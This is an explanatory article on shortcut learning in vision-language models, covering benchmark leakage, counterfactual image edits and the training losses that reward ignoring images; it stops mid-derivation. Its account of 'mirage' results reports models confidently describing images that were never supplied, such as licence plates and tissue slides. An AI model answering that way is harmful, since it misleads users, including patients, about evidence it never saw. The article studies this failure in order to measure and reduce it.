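# Shortcut learning in vision-language models and counterfactual evidence masking

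## How vision-language models answer questions and what a shortcut is

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and answer questions about pictures. A VLM can answer a question correctly without using the part of the picture that makes the answer correct. For example, when asked how many wheels a car has, it may reply "four" because cars nearly always have four wheels. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer correct, so relying on it fails in unusual cases, such as a car with three wheels. To detect shortcuts, researchers remove the decisive part of an image and check whether the answer changes. Some also train models on images altered this way, hoping the models will learn to rely on what the image shows.

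### From photograph to answer

A vision-language model (VLM) can answer a question about an image, such as "How many wheels does this car have?" for a photograph of a parked car. Most current VLMs process the image and question with a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model, according to *BtsPruner* (2026), a paper on making such models more efficient. Researchers studying shortcuts often train and test Alibaba's Qwen models, which follow this design. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the sizes.

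The encoder cuts the photograph into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a vector, a list of 1,280 numbers. It is a transformer, a network whose layers let each position draw information from other positions. In Qwen2.5-VL, four of the 32 layers let every patch draw on every other, and the rest let patches draw only on those within the same window of 112 by 112 pixels. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to VLMs, explains that the resulting vectors capture both local detail and the structure of the whole picture. A vector from the bonnet can therefore carry some information about the wheels, which makes the wheels harder to remove later.

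Next the projector joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches and passes them through a small two-layer network. The network outputs a single vector, called a visual token, with the same width as the language model's word vectors (3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version). A photograph of 448 by 448 pixels yields 1,024 patches and then 256 visual tokens, of which perhaps twenty cover the wheels.

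The language model receives these tokens in the same sequence as the question and treats them like the vectors of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes for Qwen2.5-VL. It then writes its answer one token at a time. *LRCP* (2026), another paper on efficiency, states the rule as a product of probabilities:

$$p(Y \mid F^v, F^t) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid F^v, F^t, Y_{1:j-1})$$

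$F^v$ is the set of visual tokens, $F^t$ is the set of question tokens, and $Y_{1:j-1}$ is the part of the answer the model has already written. If the answer is the single token "four", the product has one factor. The formula holds even if the answer barely depends on $F^v$. For example, a model can give "four" nearly the same probability for every photograph of a car and still produce fluent answers that are mostly right.

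The language model also brings knowledge it learned from text. Alibaba built Qwen2.5-VL on Qwen2.5, a trained text model that had already learned a great deal about cars before it processed a photograph of one. The language model is also much larger than the vision encoder. In the biggest model in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the encoder has roughly 400 million of the 235 billion parameters. Size alone does not show which part decides an answer, but it gives an idea of how much general knowledge is available alongside a few hundred visual tokens.

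### Three paths to the same answer

The evidence region is the part of the image that a correct answer depends on. For the car, it is the wheels and any place where a wheel is missing, assuming the photograph shows all of these. A side view would show only two wheels, so the model would have to infer "four". The language prior is the answer that the question's wording and general knowledge make likely before the model processes the image. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) write it as $P(a \mid Q)$, the probability of answer $a$ given only the question $Q$. A model that answers from the picture should instead compute $P(a \mid Q, I)$, which also depends on the image $I$.

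*Evidence-RL* (2026), a paper on training VLMs to depend on the right part of an image, has a diagram in which three arrows lead to one answer. The first starts at the target evidence, where the model detects the car's wheels and counts them. The second starts at irrelevant visual context, such as a car park full of ordinary saloons, which makes "four" a likely answer even though the other cars' wheels don't determine how many this one has. The third starts at language and world knowledge and bypasses the image. Because all three lead to the same answer, a reader can't tell from the answer alone which one produced it.

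The paper describes a case that closely matches the example. The picture shows a car with one wheel at the front, two at the back and a spare. The researchers sampled two answers from a model, and both were "4", which counted as correct. In one, the model reasoned that a sedan has two wheels plus two, without inspecting the picture. In the other, it found the front wheel, the rear pair and the spare and added them up. Whether a spare is a wheel that the car "has" is debatable, but a grader who checks only the final number gives both answers full marks.

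To separate these paths, a researcher needs a counterfactual input, which is a copy of the example changed in one chosen respect. Painting over the wheels closes the evidence path but leaves the car park and the general knowledge about cars unchanged. If the model's support for "four" barely changes, the wheels were contributing little. A researcher can also edit the car so that it visibly has three wheels, in which case a model that follows the prior will still answer "four". A good model should decline to answer after the first edit and answer "three" after the second.

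### Shortcuts outside vision-language models

The problem predates VLMs and also affects other models. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Most later work relies on this general definition. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the position and ignored the shape.

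At least three rules solve the original task: judge by shape, judge by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three work equally well on the training data and on a test set drawn from the same source, called independent and identically distributed data. Only data with different statistics, called out-of-distribution data, can distinguish them. Geirhos and colleagues arrange the possible rules as nested sets. Some of all possible rules fit the training data. Some of these also work on new data of the same kind, while the rest are overfitted, meaning they depend on peculiarities of the training examples. Of the rules that work on new data of the same kind, a few, including the intended one, also work on out-of-distribution data, and those that fail there are shortcuts.

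Outside the toy setting, the cues come from real regularities. Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier can learn to detect grass instead of cows and then miss a cow on a beach. One network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on its scans, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. It did noticeably worse on scans from new hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues add that collecting more data does not remove these shortcuts, because large datasets contain the same regularities. If nearly every car in a billion photographs has four wheels, a model that always answers "four" will score nearly as well as one that counts the wheels.

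### The stages of training

Developers build a VLM in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns from very large collections of captioned images, web pages, documents and plain text. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens, to align the visual tokens with the language model. It then trained all components together on roughly two trillion more. The second phase, post-training, uses far less data and shapes how the model responds to requests. Most recent attempts to remove shortcuts use one of three techniques in this phase.

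Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make a reference answer more probable for a given input. For the car, the input would be the photograph and the question, and the reference answer would be "four". Alibaba fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on about two million examples, half of them text without any image. One set of Qwen3-VL's fine-tuning examples consisted of mathematics problems with pictures, and Alibaba removed every problem that one of its models could solve without the picture.

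Preference optimisation works with pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the version called DPO, in which each training example consists of an input $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$. For a photograph of a three-wheeled car, these might be "three" and "four". Each answer $y$ gets a score for how much more probable it has become since training began:

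$$s(y) = \beta \, \bigl( \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x) \bigr)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ a fixed copy from before, and $\beta$ a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the copy. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

$$-\log \sigma\bigl( s(y_w) - s(y_l) \bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In words, training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the dispreferred one, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Qwen2.5-VL went through DPO after fine-tuning. Alibaba kept the vision encoder frozen in both steps, so they could change what the language model does with visual tokens but not what the encoder extracts from the image.

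Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a score, the reward, for each. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models. Earlier methods trained a second network of similar size to estimate how good an answer to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to one question and compares each with the others. An answer with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

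$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, with a cap on each step and a penalty for straying from a reference model. Suppose that the model answers the wheel question eight times, gets it right twice, and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The right answers then have an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are right, no answer differs from the average and the question teaches nothing. That holds even if four of the eight came from counting and four from guessing, because a reward for correctness alone cannot tell them apart.

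### How the problem came to light

Researchers first measured language priors in the forerunners of VLMs, on a task introduced in *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), which required a model to answer a free-form question about an image. The dataset had about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions, with strong regularities in the answers. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". The regularities arose partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the image, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture without one. Answering "yes" without looking at the image was correct for 87% of questions beginning "Do you see a".

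Goyal and colleagues built a second version, VQA v2, to weaken these priors. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original, and asked them to choose an image for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. Most questions were therefore paired with two similar images that had different answers, so a model that reads only the question must get one of the two wrong. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable image; a banana that is not yellow, for example, is hard to find. The best model they tested was MCB, which had won the 2016 competition on the original data. When trained on the original data, it scored 60.36% on the original questions but 54.22% on the balanced ones. Retraining it on a balanced set of the original size raised its accuracy on the balanced questions to 56.08%.

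The training and test questions in VQA v2 still followed the same statistics, so models could still use any remaining priors to answer test questions correctly. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed this advantage by redistributing the existing questions between training and test. They grouped questions by their opening words and correct answer, and put each group wholly into training or wholly into test. If the group "What color is the …, white" went into training, then "white" was not the right answer to any test question with that opening. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors". The model MCB scored 59.71% on VQA v2 and 36.33% on the rearranged version, VQA-CP v2.

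Counting questions, the kind to which the wheels belong, fared worst. The table gives accuracy on number questions from Agrawal and colleagues:

| Method | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 26.95% | 11.70% |
| Model that reads only the question | 30.97% | 11.63% |
| MCB, with image and question | 37.47% | 11.96% |

On VQA v2, MCB beat the question-only model by 6.5 points. On VQA-CP v2 the lead shrank to a third of a point, so access to the image barely helped with counting once the prior stopped helping. VQA-CP is a severe test because the prior learned in training points away from the right answer, so a model that weighed unclear visual evidence against sensible expectations would score worse. Agrawal and colleagues thought that future models should fall back on general knowledge when the visual evidence is inconclusive.

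Results from UpDn, a slightly later system, show how much of such a drop comes from the changed statistics. UpDn dates from 2018 and predates the use of large language models for this task. It scored a fixed list of possible answers and used a region-based encoder, which represents an image as a set of probable objects, whereas current encoders use a grid of patches. Shrestha and colleagues measured its accuracy at 83.4% on the training questions of VQA v2 and 64.4% on held-out ones. On VQA-CP v2, it reached 84.0% in training and 40.1% on the test. The 19-point gap on VQA v2 is ordinary overfitting. The gap on VQA-CP v2 is 44 points, and most of the additional 25 probably reflects answers that UpDn had learned to associate with the wording of the question, though the two datasets also divide their questions differently. These figures do not carry over to current models, but the problem persists.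 In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that leading VLMs answered many questions about videos correctly with the video withheld.

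## Cues that models use in place of the visual evidence

A test without images, like the one that Zhang and colleagues ran on video benchmarks, measures whether the text alone is enough to answer the questions. It doesn't show whether a model uses the image when it has one. Asked how many wheels a car has, a model might answer "four" without the photograph and still count the wheels when the photograph is included. Detecting a model that doesn't use the image it is given requires a counterfactual input, such as a swapped or edited image. Rewriting the questions can fix a benchmark that is answerable from text alone, but it won't fix a model that doesn't use images.

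The cues come from different places, and each calls for its own test. For the question about the car's wheels, they might work like this:

| Source of the cue | How it leads to "four" | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer options | "Four" is the commonest correct option in the benchmark | Withhold the image |
| Memorised image | The same photograph was in the training data | Present the same content in another visual form |
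| Knowledge about the object | The model recognises a car and recalls that cars have four wheels | Edit the car so that it has six |
| Surrounding scene | The car stands among ordinary saloons | Change the surroundings and keep the car |

### Question wording and the structure of benchmarks

*MMGist* (2026), an audit of existing benchmarks, gives two reasons why models can answer visual questions without the image. Sometimes the question or its options leave only one plausible answer. In other cases the question is about a fact that a language model has already learned in training. The researchers gave models only the text of each question and sampled eight answers. Accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions from many subjects. Newer models do better without the visual input. Zhang and colleagues found that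 Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro scored between 53% and 61% on three video benchmarks without any video, and its successor Gemini-3.1-Pro scored between 58% and 64%.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models of late 2025: Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They used three general and three medical benchmarks, and ran every question with its images and again without them, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. A mirage is an answer that a model gives as if based on an image when the image is missing or is the wrong one. The mirage score is the share of a model's accuracy that survives when the images go:

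$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

MicroVQA, one of the six benchmarks, has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of them (456) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them, so its mirage score is 43.8 / 61.5, or 71%. The models' mirage scores averaged 70–80% across all six benchmarks. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

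The score makes the text look more informative than it is because it counts lucky guesses. MicroVQA offers at most five options, so random choice gets at least 20% right. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's figures leaves 23.8 and 41.5, which lowers the share to 57%. Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added, but their counts for Gemini-3-Pro don't fit this. It answered 32.1% of MicroVQA questions correctly without images (335 questions) and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points. Those counts appear later in the paper and may come from a different run, but they suggest that the models differ more than the averages imply.

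The MicroVQA prompt also required the models to select an answer, which left little room to decline. To test models without that pressure, the researchers wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open questions about images that were never supplied. On average, the models answered without mentioning the missing image or expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate. For the same missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% among 14 models. These rates are a serious problem for anyone whose X-ray fails to upload, but a model that describes a missing image may still use an image when it receives one.

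It is less clear what the models draw on when they answer this way. *Mirage Probes* (2026) distinguishes between bias from the text and unsupported assumptions about what the image contains. Asadi and colleagues added an instruction telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, it fell in 23 subject categories, rose in five and stayed level in two. They infer that a model answering as though it had an image exploits patterns that it doesn't use when it openly guesses. The instruction may instead have made GPT-5.1 more cautious or changed how it reasoned, and the experiment can't rule that out. In either case, benchmark designers who screen questions by asking a model to guess will miss some that it can answer without the image.

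Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the frontier multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, although the radiologists had not first studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions. Alibaba released the model about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. Because a model with no vision encoder can do this well, a high score on ReXVQA is not good evidence that a model can interpret X-rays. The result does not show how the frontier models use X-rays when they have them.

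*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a similar procedure as a routine check. A text-only model trains on part of a benchmark's questions and then answers the rest, which shows how much it can learn from patterns in the benchmark. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench, both of which use templated questions. It helped little on MMMU, although OpenAI's GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions there without the image. Models therefore seem to answer MMMU questions without the image mainly by using general knowledge, and questions in the other two benchmarks mainly by using statistical patterns in the answers.

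Asadi and colleagues' remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the models being compared answered correctly without images. With three models, 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions remained. Some questions were removed only because of lucky guesses. If three models chose independently at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random choice. One possible reason is that GPT-5.1 often repeated the wrong answer it had given without the image. That would be evidence about the model as well as the benchmark, but the shortfall is only about 11 questions.

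Leakage varies widely between benchmarks, and designers can reduce it. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, brought text-only accuracy on open-ended questions down to 2–10%, compared with 11.5–33% on two older radiology benchmarks. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models lost between 34 and 61 points without the image, even on the easiest form of the questions. Leakage can also vary within one benchmark. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports losses of up to 60 points on some tasks and almost none on others. On one multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, Google's Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images.

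Even in a carefully controlled benchmark, the captions can give away the answer without the image. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) gave each image a sarcastic caption, a literal one and one that belonged to a different picture. A text classifier that saw no images told sarcastic captions from the others with 99.6% accuracy. It may have learned to tell the captions' sources apart, since the sarcastic ones came from an existing dataset and a language model wrote the literal ones. *PragMatch* also tested VLMs with the images present, adding or removing superficial cues such as hashtags while leaving the relation between caption and image unchanged. The models' answers still shifted, most of all after edits involving text inside the image.

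Swapping the image is a more general way to test models. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* reports such a test on four medical benchmarks, comparing Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two versions given further reinforcement learning for correct answers, one using text alone and the other using images and text. The version trained with images was the most accurate, at 58.8%, but it kept the same answer about 60% of the time when the image was swapped, compared with 52% for the original model. Some of those repeated answers are legitimate, since two patients can both have a normal liver. But that doesn't explain the result on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, where the version trained on text alone scored higher with the wrong image (65%) than with the right one (56%).

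### Recalled knowledge, memorised images and answer options

Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *CHIMERA*, tried to measure several cues on the same material. They collected 7,500 diagrams from Wikipedia and used 1,500 of them for testing. VLMs have probably trained on many Wikipedia diagrams, which gives shortcuts every chance to appear. The researchers prepared each diagram in three forms: the original picture, a plain graph of the facts it contains, and the same facts as sentences. They also wrote four multiple-choice questions per diagram, which required a model to recognise an element, understand a relation, connect the content to background knowledge, or draw an inference. The table gives the average accuracy of 15 open models:

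| Form of input | Recognition | Relations | Knowledge | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original diagram | 80.6% | 85.8% | 87.7% | 85.7% |
| Graph of the facts | 76.1% | 84.2% | 88.0% | 84.6% |
| Sentences | 89.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 90.1% |

The graph, a network of labelled facts, is cleaner than the original diagram, so Chi and colleagues expected models to do better on it unless they had memorised the original. Averaged over the four tasks, the models scored about 2 points higher on the originals, which the researchers attribute to memorisation. Most of the gap comes from the recognition task, and on knowledge questions the models did slightly better with the graph. Models have also been trained on far more ordinary charts than networks of this kind, which could produce a gap of this size even if they had memorised no particular images.

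The estimate for recalled knowledge is just as indirect. Recognising an element should be the easiest step and the one that depends least on background knowledge, yet the models did about 5 points worse on it than on the other tasks. Chi and colleagues conclude that recalled facts raised the scores on those other tasks. In one of their examples, Meta's LLaMA-90B mistook a scatter plot for a line graph and then described the trends in the data correctly. But recognition also had the lowest accuracy, by about 2 points, when the models received sentences instead of diagrams, so the recognition questions may be somewhat harder.

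The researchers directly tested whether models rely on patterns in the questions and options by replacing the diagram with a blank image. Every question has four options, so random guessing gives 25%. They estimated the effect of these patterns at about 15%, much larger than the other two effects. It remained even though they had already removed diagrams whose recognition question Gemini-2.0-Flash answered correctly twice in a row without the picture. One remaining question was about the colour that represents the television channel ITV4 in a graph. Without the graph, LLaMA-90B reasoned that the channel would have a distinctive colour and correctly chose teal. Larger models tended to depend less on such patterns, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL did worse on blank images than the 3-billion-parameter version.

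The blank-image test shows that some of Chimera's questions contain clues to their answers. It can't show how often a model used those clues when it had the diagram, since a model that could guess "teal" from the question might still read it from the legend. The estimates for memory and knowledge come from models that had the diagrams, but they rest on differences between averages, and those differences have other plausible explanations.

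### Typical facts about objects

If a picture shows a car with six wheels, the usual answer of four is wrong, and the picture is enough to correct it. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in 554 pairs of images. An image generator drew an ordinary subject, such as a car with four wheels or a parrot with two legs, then redrew it with a different number of parts and as few other changes as possible. The researchers checked each pair by hand. Each multiple-choice question offered four numbers, including the standard count and the edited one.

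Sixteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the edited ones. Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the edited ones. Human participants, who had only a few seconds per image, scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human figures are majority votes among 25 people, which hide individual mistakes, but they show that the edits were easy to see. Of the models' errors on edited images, 77% gave the standard count. If the models had miscounted at random, about a third of their errors would have given that count, since it was one of three wrong options.

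The models wrongly gave the standard count, such as four legs for a dog, 64–67% of the time when the edit removed parts, compared with 22–36% when it added some.

These results concern models that neglect an image they have been given, and they also help to identify the cue. When the researchers replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, accuracy barely changed, so the name in the question wasn't what prompted the answer "two". When they blurred everything except the counted parts, accuracy on edited images rose by 4.3 points. The model probably recognises a parrot in the picture and then recalls how many legs parrots have. This is not strictly a language prior, because it depends on the image, but the model still answers without using the evidence region. If the question said only "animal", withholding the image would not reveal this shortcut.

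Other interventions helped about as much. A warning that some images had unrealistic counts raised average accuracy on the edited images to 53.8%, and letting four of the models reason at length before answering added 3.8 points. Attention weights determine how much each position in a model draws on every other. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the edited parts received 35% more attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. Artificially increasing attention to those parts added 3.3 points on average across 14 open models.

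Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models have the visual evidence internally and underuse it. The attention experiment supports this for some images, since it corrected the models' answers without supplying new information. But the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model, which inflates the result, and most of the wrong answers stayed wrong. For those images, the models may have failed to extract the count, or the intervention may have been too crude to make them use it. The images are also synthetic, although a generator is almost the only practical source of matched pairs like these.

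### Objects that usually appear together

Skis usually appear with a person, so a model can treat the person as a sign of skis. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal-HalBench* by replacing the person with something that rarely accompanies skis, such as a bear. They used an image generator to make 1,387 edited versions of 757 photographs. The skis remain, so the correct answer to "Is there skis in this image?" is still yes. If accuracy falls, the model may have been relying on the person.

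Writing $X$ for the original images and $X_{cf}$ for the edited ones, the researchers define three measures:

$$\text{CAC} = \text{Acc}(X, Q_c) - \text{Acc}(X_{cf}, Q_c)$$

$$\text{AAC} = \text{Acc}(X_{cf}, Q_a) - \text{Acc}(X, Q_a)$$

$$\text{CHR} = 1 - \text{Acc}(X_{cf}, Q_{cf})$$

$Q_c$ are questions about the object that stays, such as the skis, so CAC is the loss of accuracy when its usual companion disappears. $Q_a$ are questions about an absent object that often accompanies the person, such as a snowboard. AAC is positive if a model wrongly reports fewer snowboards once the person has gone. $Q_{cf}$ are questions about the newcomer, and CHR is the share of bears that the model misses. Results for five of the nine models show how little the measures agree:

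| Model | CAC (points) | AAC (points) | CHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.8 | 0.5 | 27.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 2.8 | 7.1 | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 1.5 | 12.4% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.4 | 10.2 | 7.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.1 | 0.3 | 21.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses the least accuracy on questions about the object that stays, but it was only 70.0% accurate on them to begin with. It was also 97.6% accurate on questions about absent objects, which suggests that it readily answers "no". That tendency could also explain why it missed bears.

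Because the models had an image in both conditions, these results measure the models rather than leaks in the text. Accuracy on the remaining object fell by 1.8 to 8.1 points, far less than the 42 points in CounterCount, partly because the skis are still visible and only a supporting cue has gone. Even these losses may overstate the shortcut, because replacing the skier with a bear can damage the skis or leave unnatural edges, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They discarded poor images by hand and used a separate image-text model to confirm that the new region resembled the new object, but neither step shows that the skis were as recognisable as before. Replacing the skier with a different skier would be a useful control, since it would cause similar damage while keeping the usual companion. If accuracy fell just as far, the loss could not be attributed to the change from skier to bear.

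### When a familiar scene overrides the instruction

Vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements, can neglect the instruction and rely on the images. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. With instructions, all three completed more than 94% of the tasks on average. Without any instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1%, π0.5 completed 51.7% and π0 completed 18.5%. In most of LIBERO, the scene is enough to identify the task. In the one group of tasks where the scene stays the same and only the goal varies, no model completed more than 10.2% without instructions.

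The results so far show only that a robotics benchmark can be solved through shortcuts. To test the models themselves, Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, which pairs familiar scenes with new, feasible instructions. OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction in 0.4% of trials and the old task in 78.6%. π0.5, the best of the three models, did so in 13.2% and 60.9%. Not having learned the movements could explain why a robot fails a new task, but not why it competently performs a task that nobody requested.

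When the researchers then removed the old task's object from one group of scenes but kept the new instructions, average success doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%. The models were evidently better able to follow the instructions than their earlier results showed, and the familiar object had been drawing them away from the new task.

Fang and colleagues also tried to correct the behaviour without retraining the original model. Their method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, computes one movement with the instruction and another without it, and exaggerates the difference:

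$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega \, (a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

Here $a_{\text{cond}}$ is the movement predicted from the scene and the instruction, $a_{\text{uncond}}$ is the movement predicted from the scene alone, and $\omega$ is the strength of the correction. With $\omega = 1$ the robot behaves as before, and larger values give the instruction more influence. With a separately trained vision-only model supplying $a_{\text{uncond}}$, the correction raised π0.5's success on new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut its completion of the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%, though it still performed the old task more often than the one it had been given.

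## Why ordinary training rewards ignoring the image

During training, a vision-language model receives a photograph along with each question, so it could learn to count the wheels when asked how many there are. But if the answer is nearly always "four", counting helps very little. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) derives how much a model loses by ignoring the image, and for some questions the amount is tiny.

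### The cost of ignoring the image

Supervised training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the reference answer. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 1 bit when the model gives the reference answer a probability of 1/2, 2 bits when the probability is 1/4, and zero when the probability is 1.

Entropy measures uncertainty on the same scale. It is the average loss of a forecaster who knows the true probability of every answer but not which answer will turn up. Write $A$ for the answer, $Q$ for the question and $V$ for the image. Then $H(A \mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows only the question, and $H(A \mid Q, V)$ is the uncertainty that remains once they have also seen the image. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

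$$I(A; V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

In words, it is how much the image tells someone about the answer when they already know the question.

To see why this is also the cost of ignoring the image, suppose that a model bases its answer on some information $c$. The true probabilities of the answers given $c$ are $p(\cdot \mid c)$, and the model gives them the probabilities $r$. Its average loss is

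$$\mathbb{E}[-\log r(A)] = H\bigl(p(\cdot \mid c)\bigr) + \text{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid c) \,\|\, r\bigr)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when $r$ matches the true probabilities and positive otherwise. The model therefore does best by matching them, and its loss is then the entropy. For a model that uses the question and the image, the lowest possible loss is $H(A \mid Q, V)$. For one whose answers never vary with the image, it is $H(A \mid Q)$. Subtracting one from the other gives the result:

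$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{text}}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^*) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the best model overall and $\theta_{\text{text}}$ is the best model that ignores the image.

Suppose that 95% of the cars in the training data show four wheels, the other 5% show three, and the count is always clear from the image. The best model that ignores the image gives "four" a probability of 0.95. Its loss is 0.07 bits on each four-wheeled car and 4.32 bits on each three-wheeled one, an average of 0.29 bits. A model that counts perfectly has zero loss, so ignoring the image adds 0.29 bits to the average loss, and the model still answers correctly 95% of the time. If the question is about the car's colour and four colours are equally likely, ignoring the image adds 2 bits and the model is right only 25% of the time.

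The training loss is an average over all questions, so the same calculation applies to one kind of question within a larger set. If one question in a hundred is about wheels, a model that ignores the image for only those questions adds 0.003 bits to its average loss. It can use the image for colours, where doing so lowers the loss more, and rely on the prior for wheels. Current VLMs behave more like this than like a model that never uses the image.

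Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the training loss cannot identify whether a model uses the image. This is too strong for the wheels example, because the model that counts the wheels has a lower loss than one that ignores the image, and perfect minimisation would find the model that counts. In their appendix, they claim more carefully that the loss cannot rule out a model that ignores the image, as long as the difference in loss is small enough to tolerate. They add that their proof does not show that training produces such a model.

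Nobody can calculate $I(A; V \mid Q)$ for a real dataset, because the true probabilities are unknown. As a rough guide, Ahmed and colleagues put 4,751 questions from ten datasets to five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without the images. The table gives the models' average accuracy on five of the datasets:

| Dataset | Subject | Without image | With image |
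|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | Scanned documents | 12% | 89% |
| TextVQA | Writing in photographs | 9% | 84% |
| ReXVQA | Chest X-rays | 61% | 74% |
| MicroVQA | Microscope images | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA | Expert medical questions | 41% | 43% |

A model that ignored the image would score much worse on documents but might score almost as well on the medical questions. However, a small gain from adding the images can also mean that these models interpret medical images badly and miss information in them. The averages are also rough because the comparison excludes the 79% of questions asked without images for which GPT-5.5 returned nothing.

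### Blank and wrong images

The loss is an average over the training data, and in ordinary training data every question comes with the image it is about. The loss therefore does not measure how a model responds to a blank image or an unrelated photograph. Suppose two models behave identically on every real pair of question and image, but when shown a black rectangle and asked how many wheels there are, one declines to answer and the other says "four". Their training losses are equal, so training does not favor the one that declines.

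A model must still produce some output for a blank image. Ahmed and colleagues assume that it fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training made likely for that question:

$$p_\theta(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \sum_v \hat{p}(v \mid q)\, p_\theta(a \mid q, v)$$

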